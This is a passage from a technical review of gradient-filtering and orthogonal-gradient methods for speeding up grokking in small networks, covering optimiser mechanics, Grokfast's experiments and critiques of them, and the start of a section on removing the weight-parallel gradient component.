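# Gradient filtering and orthogonal-gradient interventions in grokking

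## Delayed generalisation and the parts of a gradient

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network answers almost every training example correctly but does badly on examples outside the training set for thousands more training steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Then its accuracy on those unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues first described the effect in *Grokking* (2022), in small networks trained to fill in tables of arithmetic.

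Researchers still disagree about what happens during the delay, and one way to find out is to interfere with training. Training computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the network's error changes with each of its adjustable weights, and uses it to adjust those weights. Several researchers have split the gradient into two parts, strengthened or weakened one of them, and recorded whether generalisation came sooner, later or not at all. If weakening a part delays grokking, that does not by itself show that grokking depends on that part, because the result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimisers in common use undo some changes to the gradient and add others.

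### Modular addition and the grok step

Most of these experiments use modular arithmetic, most often modular addition. With modulus 97, the inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 96, and the answer is their sum, minus 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The experimenter trains the network on a random fraction of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 14 comes after 13. It can memorise the training answers, or it can learn a rule that also covers the test pairs.

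Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,882 of the pairs and tested it on the other 7,527. Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, but test accuracy passed 99% only at step 33,000. For thousands of steps between those points, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9%. They call this near chance, although blind guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. Their network adds together the vectors for its two inputs, so it processes 13 + 60 and 60 + 13 identically. About a fifth of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order, so memorisation alone would score near 20%, which probably explains the gap.

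The best-known grokking curve comes from Power and colleagues, who trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to reach that level. They chose settings that would show how late generalisation can begin. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50% when the training set was already near its lower limit.

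The *grok step* is the training step at which test accuracy first passes a stated threshold, though accuracy may fall again later. Power and colleagues set the threshold at 99%. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used 90% to catch the start of the rise rather than its plateau. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, used 95% and counted a run as grokking only if it crossed that threshold at least 500 passes through the training data after training accuracy had reached 100%. These differences make grok steps hard to compare across papers, and so do differences in training settings. Xu's networks grok addition at about 2,900 steps under one group of settings and at about 570,000 under a slower one.

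### From gradient to weight change

Write *w* for the vector of all the weights and *g* for the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to *w*. The loss is the error measure that training lowers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes *g* on a random batch of training examples and steps against it:

w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate. Momentum replaces *g* with a running total of past gradients, m ← βm + g, where β is a little below 1. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that alternate cancel. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero at every step, in the simplest version by subtracting a further ηλw, where λ is the decay strength.

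Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimiser that also adapts the step to the size of recent gradients, one weight at a time. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, changed how weight decay enters it, and the result, AdamW, is the usual optimiser in grokking experiments. At step *t* it computes

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

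w_t = w_{t−1} − η [ m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) + λ w_{t−1} ]

Every operation here, including the square and the division, acts on each coordinate separately. The first line is an average of recent gradients, and the second is an average of their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero when gradients vanish. Each weight moves by roughly η per step while its gradient keeps the same sign, regardless of the gradient's size.

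The decay term λw is outside the division. In the older method, coupled decay, the optimiser adds λw to the gradient first, so the division rescales both. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that the two methods are equivalent for SGD, up to a factor of the learning rate, but not for Adam. Their formula does not multiply the decay by η, whereas PyTorch's *AdamW* does. Grokking papers often quote a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With these settings, the decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step in PyTorch, but would erase the weights at every step in the original formula.

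Weight decay has a large effect on the delay. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports tests on addition modulo 113 with five optimiser variants and three random seeds each. All 15 runs with a decay of 1 grokked, between steps 11,400 and 21,900, while none did within 50,000 steps without decay. Weight decay was therefore necessary under this fixed recipe, but it is not necessary in general, since the million-step division run of Power and colleagues used none.

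The strength of the decay also affects the delay. Manir and Rupa trained a network by SGD with momentum and found that the average delay fell from 220,000 steps at a decay of 0.0001 to about 25,000 at 0.001. At 0.002 the network could no longer fit the training set, so grokking could not occur. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with AdamW. No run grokked within 400,000 steps at a decay of 0.01, and the average delay was about 203,000 steps at 0.1 and 44,000 at 1. A decay of 5 gave the shortest average delay, 24,000 steps over three seeds, but this apparent optimum is probably noise, because the five-seed averages at 1 and 5 were both 50,800 steps.

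The optimiser also changes the result, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the settings. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares AdamW with plain SGD at the same learning rate of 0.001 and the same weight decay of 1. AdamW grokked in all three runs, while SGD never fitted the training set and its training accuracy stayed at 1.9%. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports the same failure in all five seeds and attributes it to decay overwhelming learning from the start. The update rule supports this explanation. At learning rate η, SGD moves a weight w by η times its gradient, and decay shrinks it by ηw, so the weight settles at about the size of its gradient, which is close to zero. By contrast, AdamW's step stays near η even when the gradient is tiny.

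*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tuned SGD separately, to a learning rate of 0.3 and a decay of 0.0025. SGD then reached 90% test accuracy on modular addition in a median of 800 steps, within the range of the competing methods, so the results above don't show that SGD is bad at grokking.

The same caution applies to Muon, an optimiser with a reputation for fast grokking. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports a mean of about 103 epochs (passes through the training data) for Muon and 153 for AdamW. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports medians of 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW. Both optimisers fitted the training set between steps 200 and 800, so nearly all of the difference lies in the delay between fitting and generalising. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, measured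 1,856 steps for Muon and 2,372 for AdamW on addition modulo 97 at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.003 the gap closed, with 881 steps for Muon and 838 for AdamW. Tripling the learning rate sped up grokking under AdamW far more than switching to Muon did. A gradient intervention that makes the updates larger could bring grokking forward for that reason alone.

### Parallel and orthogonal components

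To split a gradient one needs something to split it against, a *reference direction*. For a single vector *r*, the parallel component of *g* is its projection onto *r*, and the orthogonal component is the remainder:

g∥ = (g·r / r·r) r  and  g⊥ = g − g∥

The two parts are at right angles and add up to *g*. Suppose a network has only two weights, currently (3, 4), the gradient *g* is (−2, −1), and the reference *r* is the weight vector itself. Then *g*·*r* is −6 − 4 = −10 and *r*·*r* is 25, so the parallel part is −0.4 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). The orthogonal part is (−0.8, 0.6).

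Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the parallel component here pushes the weights outwards and the orthogonal component turns them. With a learning rate of 0.1, a full SGD step moves the weights to (3.2, 4.1) and increases their length from 5 to about 5.20. A step using only the orthogonal component moves them to (3.08, 3.94), with a length of about 5.001.

The orthogonal part of a gradient is defined only relative to a reference direction. Splitting the same gradient against (1, 0) gives a parallel component of (−2, 0) and an orthogonal component of (0, −1). Their lengths are still 2 and 1, but an SGD step using the new orthogonal component raises the second weight, whereas the old one lowered it.

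The reference can also be a whole subspace. Collect *K* directions as the columns of a matrix *B*, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another (an orthonormal basis). Then

g∥ = BBᵀg  and  g⊥ = g − BBᵀg

The product Bᵀg measures how far the gradient extends along each column of *B*, and multiplying by *B* turns those measurements into a vector. With the single column (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) scaled to length 1, the formula again gives (−1.2, −1.6).

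Xu's networks have about 290,000 weights, and the subspaces have 16 to 24 directions. A random vector in a space of that size has less than 1% of its length inside such a subspace. Gradients are not random vectors, but the component orthogonal to the subspace can easily be almost the whole gradient, and shrinking it then reduces the size of the whole update.

Researchers have divided the gradient in four main ways. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) splits it by time scale into a slow component, which remains after averaging over many recent steps, and a fast remainder. These two parts need not be at right angles. ⊥Grad removes the component parallel to the current weights. A third method breaks the gradient of a weight matrix into singular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The fourth, Xu's, uses the directions in which the weights mostly moved during an earlier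 run.

| Division | Reference | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| By time scale | An average of past gradients | Grokfast amplifies the slow component |
| By the weight vector | The current weights | ⊥Grad removes the parallel component |
| By singular directions | The gradient or momentum matrix itself | Muon and Egalitarian Gradient Descent equalise the strengths |
| By a past trajectory | The main directions of an earlier run | Xu shrinks the orthogonal component |

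The terms in the third row are easy to misread. Muon "orthogonalises" its momentum matrix by setting every singular value to about 1. It doesn't remove any component or make the matrix orthogonal to something else. Sager and colleagues use the word differently again, and in some runs they add a component orthogonal to the gradient itself. When that component stayed fixed for the whole run, the network fitted its training set, but its test accuracy remained near zero for 15,000 epochs.

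### What Adam does to a rescaled gradient

Suppose an intervention multiplies every gradient by the same positive constant *c*, from the first step onwards. The average *m* is a weighted sum of gradients, so it becomes *cm*. The average *v* is a weighted sum of squared gradients, so it becomes *c*²*v*. Leaving ε aside,

c m̂ / √(c² v̂) = m̂ / √v̂

and the step is exactly what it was. Kingma and Ba gave this argument as a point in Adam's favour, since it spares the user from worrying about the scale of the loss. SGD would take steps *c* times as long.

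For anyone who wants to weaken one part of a gradient, the cancellation has an awkward consequence. Multiply the orthogonal component by a positive factor *b* and leave the parallel one alone. The new gradient is

g∥ + b g⊥ = b (g∥/b + g⊥)

and the common factor *b* cancels. Under Adam, cutting the orthogonal component to a tenth is the same as leaving it in place and multiplying the parallel component by ten. The steps do not get much shorter. A run meant to show what happens with less of one component also shows what happens with a great deal more of the other, and if grokking then fails, either change could be responsible. Under SGD the same edit would simply weaken the orthogonal component.

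The edit has no effect in one special case. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states in general form that Adam's updates stay the same when each weight's gradient is multiplied by its own positive factor, provided that the factor never changes and ε is zero. With the reference (1, 0) again, halving the orthogonal component changes (−2, −1) to (−2, −0.5). If the experimenter does this at every step, Adam follows the same path as it would without the edit.

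Sager and colleagues tested directly whether the gradient's relative size is what matters. Using Adam with coupled decay, they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in a layer received one of equal length. This raised a measure of how evenly the neurons share the outgoing weights, which has a maximum of 1, from 0.606 to 0.993. They got 0.993 again when they left the gradients unchanged and divided each neuron's decay term by the factor that had multiplied its gradient. When they multiplied both the gradient and the decay by that factor, the measure was 0.574, near its starting value. The change therefore depended almost entirely on the gradient's size relative to the decay, rather than its absolute size.

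The cancellation is only approximate in practice. It requires a constant factor, but many interventions begin partway through training or change strength from step to step, and Adam's two averages adjust to such changes at different speeds. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.98, the values that Power and colleagues and Xu used, *m* averages over roughly the last 10 steps and *v* over roughly the last 50. If a steady gradient suddenly drops to a tenth of its size, the steps shrink to about 17% of their normal length after 50 steps, recover to 60% after 200, and are nearly back to normal after 400. With the default β₂ of 0.999, recovery takes around 8,000 steps, which is longer than some of the grokking runs above.

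The constant ε matters once gradients become very small, which may happen late in a run, long after the network has fitted its training data. If √v̂ has fallen to 10⁻⁹ while ε is 10⁻⁸, ε makes up most of the denominator and the step is close to ηm̂/ε. Halving the gradient then nearly halves the step, as it would in SGD. An intervention that shrinks the gradient can itself make a weight's √v̂ small relative to ε.

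Many training recipes, including Xu's, use gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient before the optimiser receives it. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes that length over all gradients together, as if they formed one vector. Suppose the cap is 1 and the weights are (3, 4), as in the earlier example. The full gradient (−2, −1) has length 2.24, so clipping scales it down, and its orthogonal component falls from length 1 to 0.45. If the parallel component is removed before clipping, the remainder already has length 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The removal therefore more than doubles the orthogonal push, and this time it would do so under SGD as well. Under Adam, the clipping factor does not cancel exactly because it varies from step to step.

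Weight decay raises a different problem. AdamW applies it separately from the gradient, so editing the gradient does not change it. If an experimenter restricts the gradient to the direction (1, 0) to keep the second weight fixed, that weight still falls from 4 to about 1.5 in a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1. With SGD, multiplying the whole gradient *g* by *c* < 1 changes the balance between learning and decay. Because cg + λw = c(g + (λ/c)w), the run behaves as though the learning rate were multiplied by *c* and the decay by 1/*c*. The sweeps by Manir and Rupa show how much changing the decay alone can do.

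Even without decay, an edited gradient may not keep its direction, because Adam divides each coordinate by a different number. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022), which proposes a variant that avoids this for geometric problems, notes that Adam's rule pushes each adjusted gradient towards plus or minus 1. For the earlier orthogonal component, (−0.8, 0.6), m̂ on the first step is the gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value, so the division gives (−1, 1). The dot product with the weights (3, 4) changes from 0 to 1, so the step again has a component along the weights, which the projection had removed.

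The error here is about 8 degrees. With weights of (10, 1) it would be 39 degrees, because the orthogonal direction is then far from any direction whose coordinates are equal in size. If a gradient is confined to a subspace, the division generally tilts the step out of it too, unless the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes. To keep the weights inside the subspace, an experimenter has to project the finished step, including weight decay.

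## Amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient

Gradient filtering in grokking began with Grokfast, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024. At each step, Grokfast averages recent gradients to obtain their slow component, adds a multiple of it to the current gradient, and passes the sum to an ordinary optimiser.

Training accuracy rises within a few hundred steps and test accuracy rises tens of thousands of steps later, so Lee and colleagues supposed that the weight changes also have two time scales. They treated the successive changes of each weight as a signal, which can be broken down into slow and fast oscillations. They hypothesised that the fast oscillations produce overfitting and the slow ones produce generalisation. If so, amplifying the slow oscillations should make grokking happen sooner.

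### Two ways of averaging past gradients

The first version, Grokfast-MA, uses a moving average. At each step it computes the gradient g_t on a batch and puts it in a queue that holds the last *w* gradients. It then averages the queue, multiplies the average by a factor λ and adds the result to g_t:

ĝ_t = g_t + λ (g_t + g_{t−1} + … + g_{t−w+1}) / w

The optimiser receives ĝ_t in place of g_t. Here λ is the amplification factor, not the weight decay strength. The released code applies the filter only once the queue is full, so with *w* = 100 the first 99 steps use the unfiltered gradient.

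Storing 100 past gradients takes a lot of memory. The second version, Grokfast-EMA, keeps a single running average μ instead:

μ_t = α μ_{t−1} + (1 − α) g_t

ĝ_t = g_t + λ μ_t

A gradient from *k* steps ago has weight (1 − α)αᵏ in μ. With α = 0.98, the newest gradient has a weight of 2%, which halves every 34 steps. The published pseudocode starts μ at the model's initial parameters, but the released code starts it at the first gradient, which makes more sense for an average of gradients.

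### What the filter counts as slow

To see how strongly Grokfast-EMA amplifies each frequency, suppose that one weight's gradient oscillates as g_t = e^{iωt}, where ω is the frequency in radians per step. Once it has settled, the average oscillates at the same frequency, so μ_t = M g_t for some constant M. Since g_{t−1} = e^{−iω} g_t, the rule for μ gives M = αMe^{−iω} + (1 − α). Solving for M, the filter multiplies the gradient by

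1 + λ (1 − α) / (1 − αe^{−iω})

The absolute value of this number is the gain. A constant gradient has ω = 0, so the fraction equals 1 and the gain is 1 + λ, or 3 when λ = 2. The fastest possible oscillation changes sign at every step. Then ω = π, e^{−iω} = −1, and the gain is 1 + 2 × 0.02/1.98, or about 1.02. In between, for α = 0.98 and λ = 2:

| Steps per oscillation | Gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 |
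| 10 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.88 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 |

The memory of this filter is about 1/(1 − α) = 50 steps, whereas the delay in the main experiment was about 39,000 steps. The filter therefore cannot selectively amplify changes on the time scale of grokking. It amplifies a component that changes over thousands of steps, but it gives nearly the same boost to anything that persists for several hundred, which can include the gradient that initially fits the training set.

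Lee and colleagues explain in the notes to their code how they chose the cutoff. In the original grokking report, generalisation came about 100 times later than overfitting, so they aimed for a hundredfold acceleration and began their search with a window of 100 steps and an α for which α¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.1. This is a rule of thumb, because a ratio of two durations does not determine a number of steps. If halving the learning rate doubled both durations, the ratio would still be 100, but generalisation would take twice as many steps.

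The filter may be better described as separating the gradient shared across batches from the differences between them. The full multiplication table modulo 97 fills fewer than 19 batches of 512 examples, so 50 steps cover more than two passes through the training data, and the differences between batches largely average out. If these differences were independent from step to step, the running average would reduce their variance by a factor of (1 + α)/(1 − α) = 99, as much as averaging 99 batches. The slow component is then close to a slightly outdated gradient over the whole training set, and this shared gradient is mainly what Grokfast amplifies.

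### The modular multiplication experiments

The main test was multiplication modulo 97. Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 423,000 weights, using Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and counted the steps until validation accuracy reached 95%.

| Run | Weight decay | Steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | none | 39,890 |
| Grokfast-MA from the start | none | 2,940 |
| Grokfast-MA from step 500 | none | 1,920 |
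| Slow component only, from step 500 | none | did not converge |
| Grokfast-MA from the start | 0.01 | 790 |
| Grokfast-EMA from the start | 0.005 | 910 |

The moving-average runs used an amplification factor of λ = 5 and a window of 100 steps. Lee and colleagues chose these values by a grid search over four amplification factors, from 1 to 10, and seven windows, from 2 to 200 steps. Increasing either value indefinitely did not help. Waiting to apply the filter until step 500, roughly when the network had overfitted, made grokking about 1.5 times faster than filtering from the start.

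The often-quoted fifty-fold speed-up is in steps, from 39,890 to 790. The speed-up in running time on the same graphics card was only about twenty-fold, from 5,984 seconds to 292, because averaging 100 stored gradients raised the time per step from 0.15 to 0.37 seconds. Grokfast-EMA added almost nothing to the time per step and finished in 137 seconds, nearly 44 times faster than the baseline. Lee and colleagues report no spread over random seeds for the step counts, although they repeated the runs five times to measure how far the weights travelled.

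The fifty-fold figure compares a run that has both a filter and weight decay with one that has neither. The filter alone accounts for a factor of 13.6, and adding decay to the filtered run contributes another 3.7. Lee and colleagues tried the same decay without the filter and found that training became unstable, but they did not search for a decay that suited Adam alone. *A simple method for accelerating grokking*, a LessWrong post, objects to the comparison on these grounds and reports a baseline with weight decay that grokked in about 2,000 steps. Dividing 2,000 by 790 gives only a rough estimate of the filter's contribution because that run used different code, but the advantage over a well-chosen decay may be closer to twofold or threefold than to fifty-fold.

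Filtered runs were still fast when vuciv reran Grokfast-EMA for *Delayed Compression*, using a copy of the original code and a new search over its settings. Multiplication took 710 steps, subtraction 1,190 and addition 1,300, but division did not reach 95% within the 2,000-step budget. The best α was 0.95, which gives a memory of only 20 steps, even further from the length of the delay. An unfiltered run also took 710 steps on multiplication when a penalty on weight size was switched on after overfitting.

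*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) compares Grokfast with a baseline at the same weight decay of 0.1. The best Grokfast setting improved on the baseline, and every run grokked, so the filter seems to have some effect beyond weight decay. However, the mean grok step was still 372,100, with a spread of 37,600. These runs used α = 0.999, which gives a memory of 1,000 steps and is above the range of 0.8 to 0.99 that Lee and colleagues recommend.

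### Images, molecules and film reviews

Lee and colleagues also tested Grokfast-EMA on three tasks outside arithmetic. In each, training on a small dataset produced a gap between training and test performance. They also enlarged the initial weights for two of the tasks.

The image task used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and a three-layer network whose initial weights were eight times the usual size. Grokfast cut the number of training steps before grokking from 44,022 to 2,001, a factor of 22, and raised final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. The results table gives the threshold for grokking as 95% validation accuracy, but neither final accuracy reaches it, so the actual threshold must have been different.

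The filter itself can hardly explain such a large speed-up. With α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, it had a memory of five steps and amplified the slow component of the gradient by at most 10%. The published commands also set weight decay to 2.0 for the filtered run but leave it at the script's default for the baseline. Weight decay strongly affects grokking, so it is the more likely cause of most of the speed-up.

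The other two tasks have no grok step to compare. One network predicted a property of molecules from the QM9 dataset, using a total of 100 molecules for training and testing. Its minimum validation loss was 0.00348 with the filter and 0.00659 without it. Another network classified 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, with 90% accuracy with the filter and 84% without it. Here too the commands set weight decay only for the filtered runs, at 0.01 for the molecules and 10 for the reviews, so these tests do not isolate the filter's effect. They do show that the method can be applied to different kinds of network.

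### From faster grokking to a cause

Lee and colleagues call the slow component "generalization-inducing" and the fast one "overfitting-yielding". Later papers have repeated the inference. Manir and Rupa, for example, cite the fifty-fold speed-up as a sign that slowly varying gradient directions drive generalisation. The argument assumes that the two components have these separate roles, that amplifying the slow part of the gradient amplifies the slow part of the weight changes, and that the speed-up shows what causes generalisation in ordinary training.

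The training curves do not establish these separate roles. Test accuracy may rise late because the weights must move further to generalise than to fit the training data, even if the same steady gradient drives both. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 17 using the full training set at every step, so batches did not differ. The network fitted the training data by about step 400 but did not pass 90% test accuracy until about step 10,500. If "fast" means the part of the gradient that changes from batch to batch, then neither overfitting nor the delay requires it.

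The second assumption has been proved only for some optimisers. For SGD, with or without momentum, the update is a fixed weighted sum of current and past gradients. Filtering the gradients before taking this sum gives the same result as filtering the updates afterwards, because two such linear operations can be done in either order. The proof does not cover Adam, which divides by √v̂, a quantity that depends on the gradients. All the reported Grokfast experiments used Adam or AdamW.

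A rough calculation shows that under Adam, Grokfast instead acts like a higher learning rate for weights whose gradients are mostly noise, and changes little for the rest. Suppose a weight's gradient has a steady part of 1 and random batch noise with a standard deviation of 10. Adam's average step is about η × 1/√(1 + 100), or 0.10η. Filtering with α = 0.98 and λ = 2 raises the steady part to 3 but the noise only to about 10.6, so the average step rises to 0.27η. If the steady part is 10 and the noise 1, the filter raises the step only from 0.995η to 0.999η.

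With λ = 5, the steady movement can grow at most sixfold, but grokking without weight decay came 13.6 times sooner. An increase in the steady movement alone would therefore not explain the whole speedup, unless the one reported baseline was unusually slow.

The filtered runs also took a different path from the baseline, rather than the same path more quickly. Averaged over five runs, the filtered network was about eight times further from its starting weights than the baseline at step 500. By the end, the baseline had moved 16 times further from its start than the filtered network. Lee and colleagues concluded that Grokfast leads to a different solution, closer to the starting weights. The end points are hard to compare, though, because the filtered run had weight decay, while the baseline had none and ran for 300,000 steps. Even so, if Grokfast reaches a different solution by a different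 path, its speed is weak evidence about what causes generalisation in an ordinary run.

Lee and colleagues tested the claim more directly by using only the slow component. They replaced the gradient with λ times its moving average, either from the start or from step 500. Training became unstable and much slower, and the run that switched at step 500 never converged. The slow component alone was not enough, at least in this set-up, and they concluded that faster grokking needs both the slow and fast components.

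However, the failure does not show that batch noise is useful, because averaging also adds lag. The gradients in a 100-step window are on average about 50 steps old, so the optimiser keeps moving the weights in a direction after it has stopped helping. Plain gradient descent in a single direction of curvature *h* is stable as long as ηh is below 2. Replacing the current gradient with the average of the last *w* gradients lowers this limit to 2w sin²(π/2w), which is about 0.05 for *w* = 100. Adam changes these numbers but does not remove the lag. The current gradient may therefore have been necessary because it was up to date. A run with much larger batches could separate the two explanations, because it would remove most of the noise without adding lag.

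Another result counts against a special link between slow gradients and generalisation, and suggests that amplifying the slow gradient helps only when it leads towards a solution that generalises. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), adding Grokfast at λ = 2 to a training method that shapes the network's internal representations stopped all ten seeds from grokking.

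### Momentum, learning rate and batch size

Grokfast's running average looks much like ordinary momentum, but Lee and colleagues point to two differences. Grokfast adds the average to the current gradient instead of replacing the gradient with it, and does so before the optimiser, which may have its own momentum. They note that Grokfast more closely resembles Nesterov's momentum, a variant that also combines the current gradient with the running total.

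With plain SGD, the update −η(g + λμ) is exactly an ordinary gradient step plus a momentum step. For α = 0.98 and λ = 2, the momentum step has a momentum coefficient of 0.98 and a learning rate of 0.04η.

Ordinary momentum favours low frequencies more strongly than Grokfast does. With β = 0.9, it multiplies a constant gradient by 10 and an alternating one by 0.53, a ratio of 19, compared with about 3 for Grokfast. Grokfast adds a longer memory while keeping the current gradient at full strength.

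Lee and colleagues varied the window, the amplification, the starting point and the weight decay. They reported no runs with a different learning rate, a larger β₁ in Adam, larger batches, or NAdam (Adam with Nesterov momentum). Each of these changes could speed up grokking without a separate filter.

The best evidence on momentum and the learning rate comes from Kim, who derived a formula for the grokking delay in models whose output is linear in their weights. Once such a model has fitted the training set, some weight changes affect its test predictions but not its training predictions. The loss has no gradient along those directions, so only weight decay moves the weights along them. If the decay term passes through the momentum average, as in coupled decay, the delay is roughly proportional to (1 − β)/(η × decay strength), where β is the momentum coefficient and η is the learning rate.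 Raising β from 0.8 to 0.95 should then cut the delay to a quarter, and doubling η should halve it.

Kim tested the formula on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum, all using the same initialisation and training split. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the step at which they reached it followed the formula closely, with a fitted slope of 1.01 on logarithmic scales, where exact proportionality would give 1. The formula describes the timing better than the mechanism. The relevant directions rotated during training, so the weights did not move quite as the linear theory predicts.

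Grokfast should not speed up this process, because it filters the loss gradient before the optimiser adds weight decay, and that gradient is zero along the directions in question. Kim's theory also does not cover Adam or grokking without weight decay, the conditions under which Grokfast alone gave its 13.6-fold speed-up. Momentum and Grokfast may therefore shorten the delay for different reasons, despite their similar formulas.

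Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) also start from momentum in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*. They first train without weight decay until the network fits its training set. Then they switch decay on and set the momentum coefficient to 1 − 2√(η × decay strength), the value at which the weights settle fastest without oscillating. In their quadratic approximation, this takes about the square root of the number of steps that gradient descent needs. On modular addition with a fixed budget, the method reached 95.1% test accuracy over ten seeds, against 70.1% for Adam and 1.8% for SGD. The method changes both the momentum and the timing of decay, so these scores don't show how much each contributed, and the comparison did not include Grokfast.

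A higher learning rate is the simplest alternative, and researchers knew of its effect before Grokfast. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that grokking came sooner as the learning rate rose, up to a threshold that depended on weight decay. Xu found the same trend in 108 runs at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, with addition grokking almost immediately at 0.003 and above. In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, tripling AdamW's learning rate to 0.003 cut the median grok step from 2,200 to 650, although one of three seeds failed at the higher rate. None of these experiments tested a filter, but they show that an Adam baseline with a learning rate fixed at 0.001 can grok much later than one with a higher rate.

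Whether a change speeds up grokking also depends on the measure used. Wang's AdamW runs first crossed the accuracy threshold much sooner at a learning rate of 0.003 than at 0.001, but generalisation became stable later, at step 7,769 instead of 6,044. Grokfast's headline figures record only when accuracy reached the threshold, so there could be a similar trade-off that they don't show.

There is less evidence on batch size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that one fitted parameter in its model of grokking times fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when every step used the full training set. Batch size therefore affects the time scales, but that experiment did not use a filter either.

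Later papers have mostly compared Grokfast with other accelerators. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) includes it alongside ⊥Grad, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) criticises it as a heuristic that needs a search over settings for each task. No one appears to have published the more basic comparison of Adam with and without the filter, with learning rate, momentum, batch size and decay tuned separately for each.

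## Removing the gradient component parallel to the weights

⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad") removes the component of the gradient parallel to the current weights, whereas Grokfast adds a term to the gradient. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) proposed ⊥Grad in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* to test an explanation of grokking. They argue that once a network has fitted its training set, most of each further step only scales up its outputs, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. They call this naïve loss minimisation (NLM) and hold it responsible for the delay before generalisation. They also argue that the outputs eventually grow so large that a rounding error, softmax collapse, deletes part of the gradient and halts learning.

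Their main task was addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two fully connected hidden layers of 200 units each. Training used 40% of the 12,769 pairs, all of them at every step, and no weight decay. With the usual loss and optimiser, the MLP fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed at chance.

### How larger weights lower the loss

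The network computes one output for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the largest output. Call the outputs z₁ to z_K and the correct answer y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

loss = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} e^{z_k − z_y})

If the prediction is correct, every difference z_k − z_y is negative. Multiplying all the outputs by a number above 1 makes these differences more negative, so the loss falls, but the prediction stays the same. With outputs of (2, 1, 0) and the first answer correct, the loss is 0.41, and doubling the outputs lowers it to 0.14. If the second answer were correct, doubling them would raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Scaling up the outputs is therefore guaranteed to lower the training loss only once the network gets every training example right.

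Larger weights can produce this scaling. A network is homogeneous of degree *L* if multiplying all its weights by a positive number *c* multiplies its outputs by cᴸ. An MLP has this property if it has no bias terms (constants added in each layer) and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Each weight matrix then contributes one factor of *c*, so doubling the weights of an MLP with three matrices multiplies its outputs by eight.

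Homogeneity also determines the sign of the gradient's parallel component. Differentiating f(cw) = cᴸf(w) with respect to *c*, at c = 1, gives w·∇z_k = L z_k. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is the predicted probability p_k, minus 1 for the correct answer. By the chain rule, each training example contributes

w·g = −L (z_y − Σ_k p_k z_k)

The sum is a weighted average of the outputs, so the bracket is positive whenever z_y is the largest output. Every correctly classified example therefore makes w·g more negative. SGD subtracts the gradient, so this lengthens the weights.

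This equation does not give the size of the parallel component, which Prieto and colleagues measured by cosine similarity. This is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. After the networks had fitted the training set, the similarity between the weight updates and the weights rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. In the transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that convert symbols to vectors and back. MLPs with bias terms are not exactly homogeneous, but they behaved much like those without.

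### Softmax collapse

Cross-entropy uses the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Software first subtracts the largest output from all the others, so for a correct prediction the sum is 1 + Σ e^{z_k − z_y}, where z_y is the output for the correct answer and the z_k are the outputs for the wrong ones. The common number format float32 keeps 24 binary digits, so neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) apart, and adding less than half of this to 1 gives 1 again. If only one wrong answer contributes significantly to the sum, its exponential is lost to rounding when the gap between the two outputs exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6.

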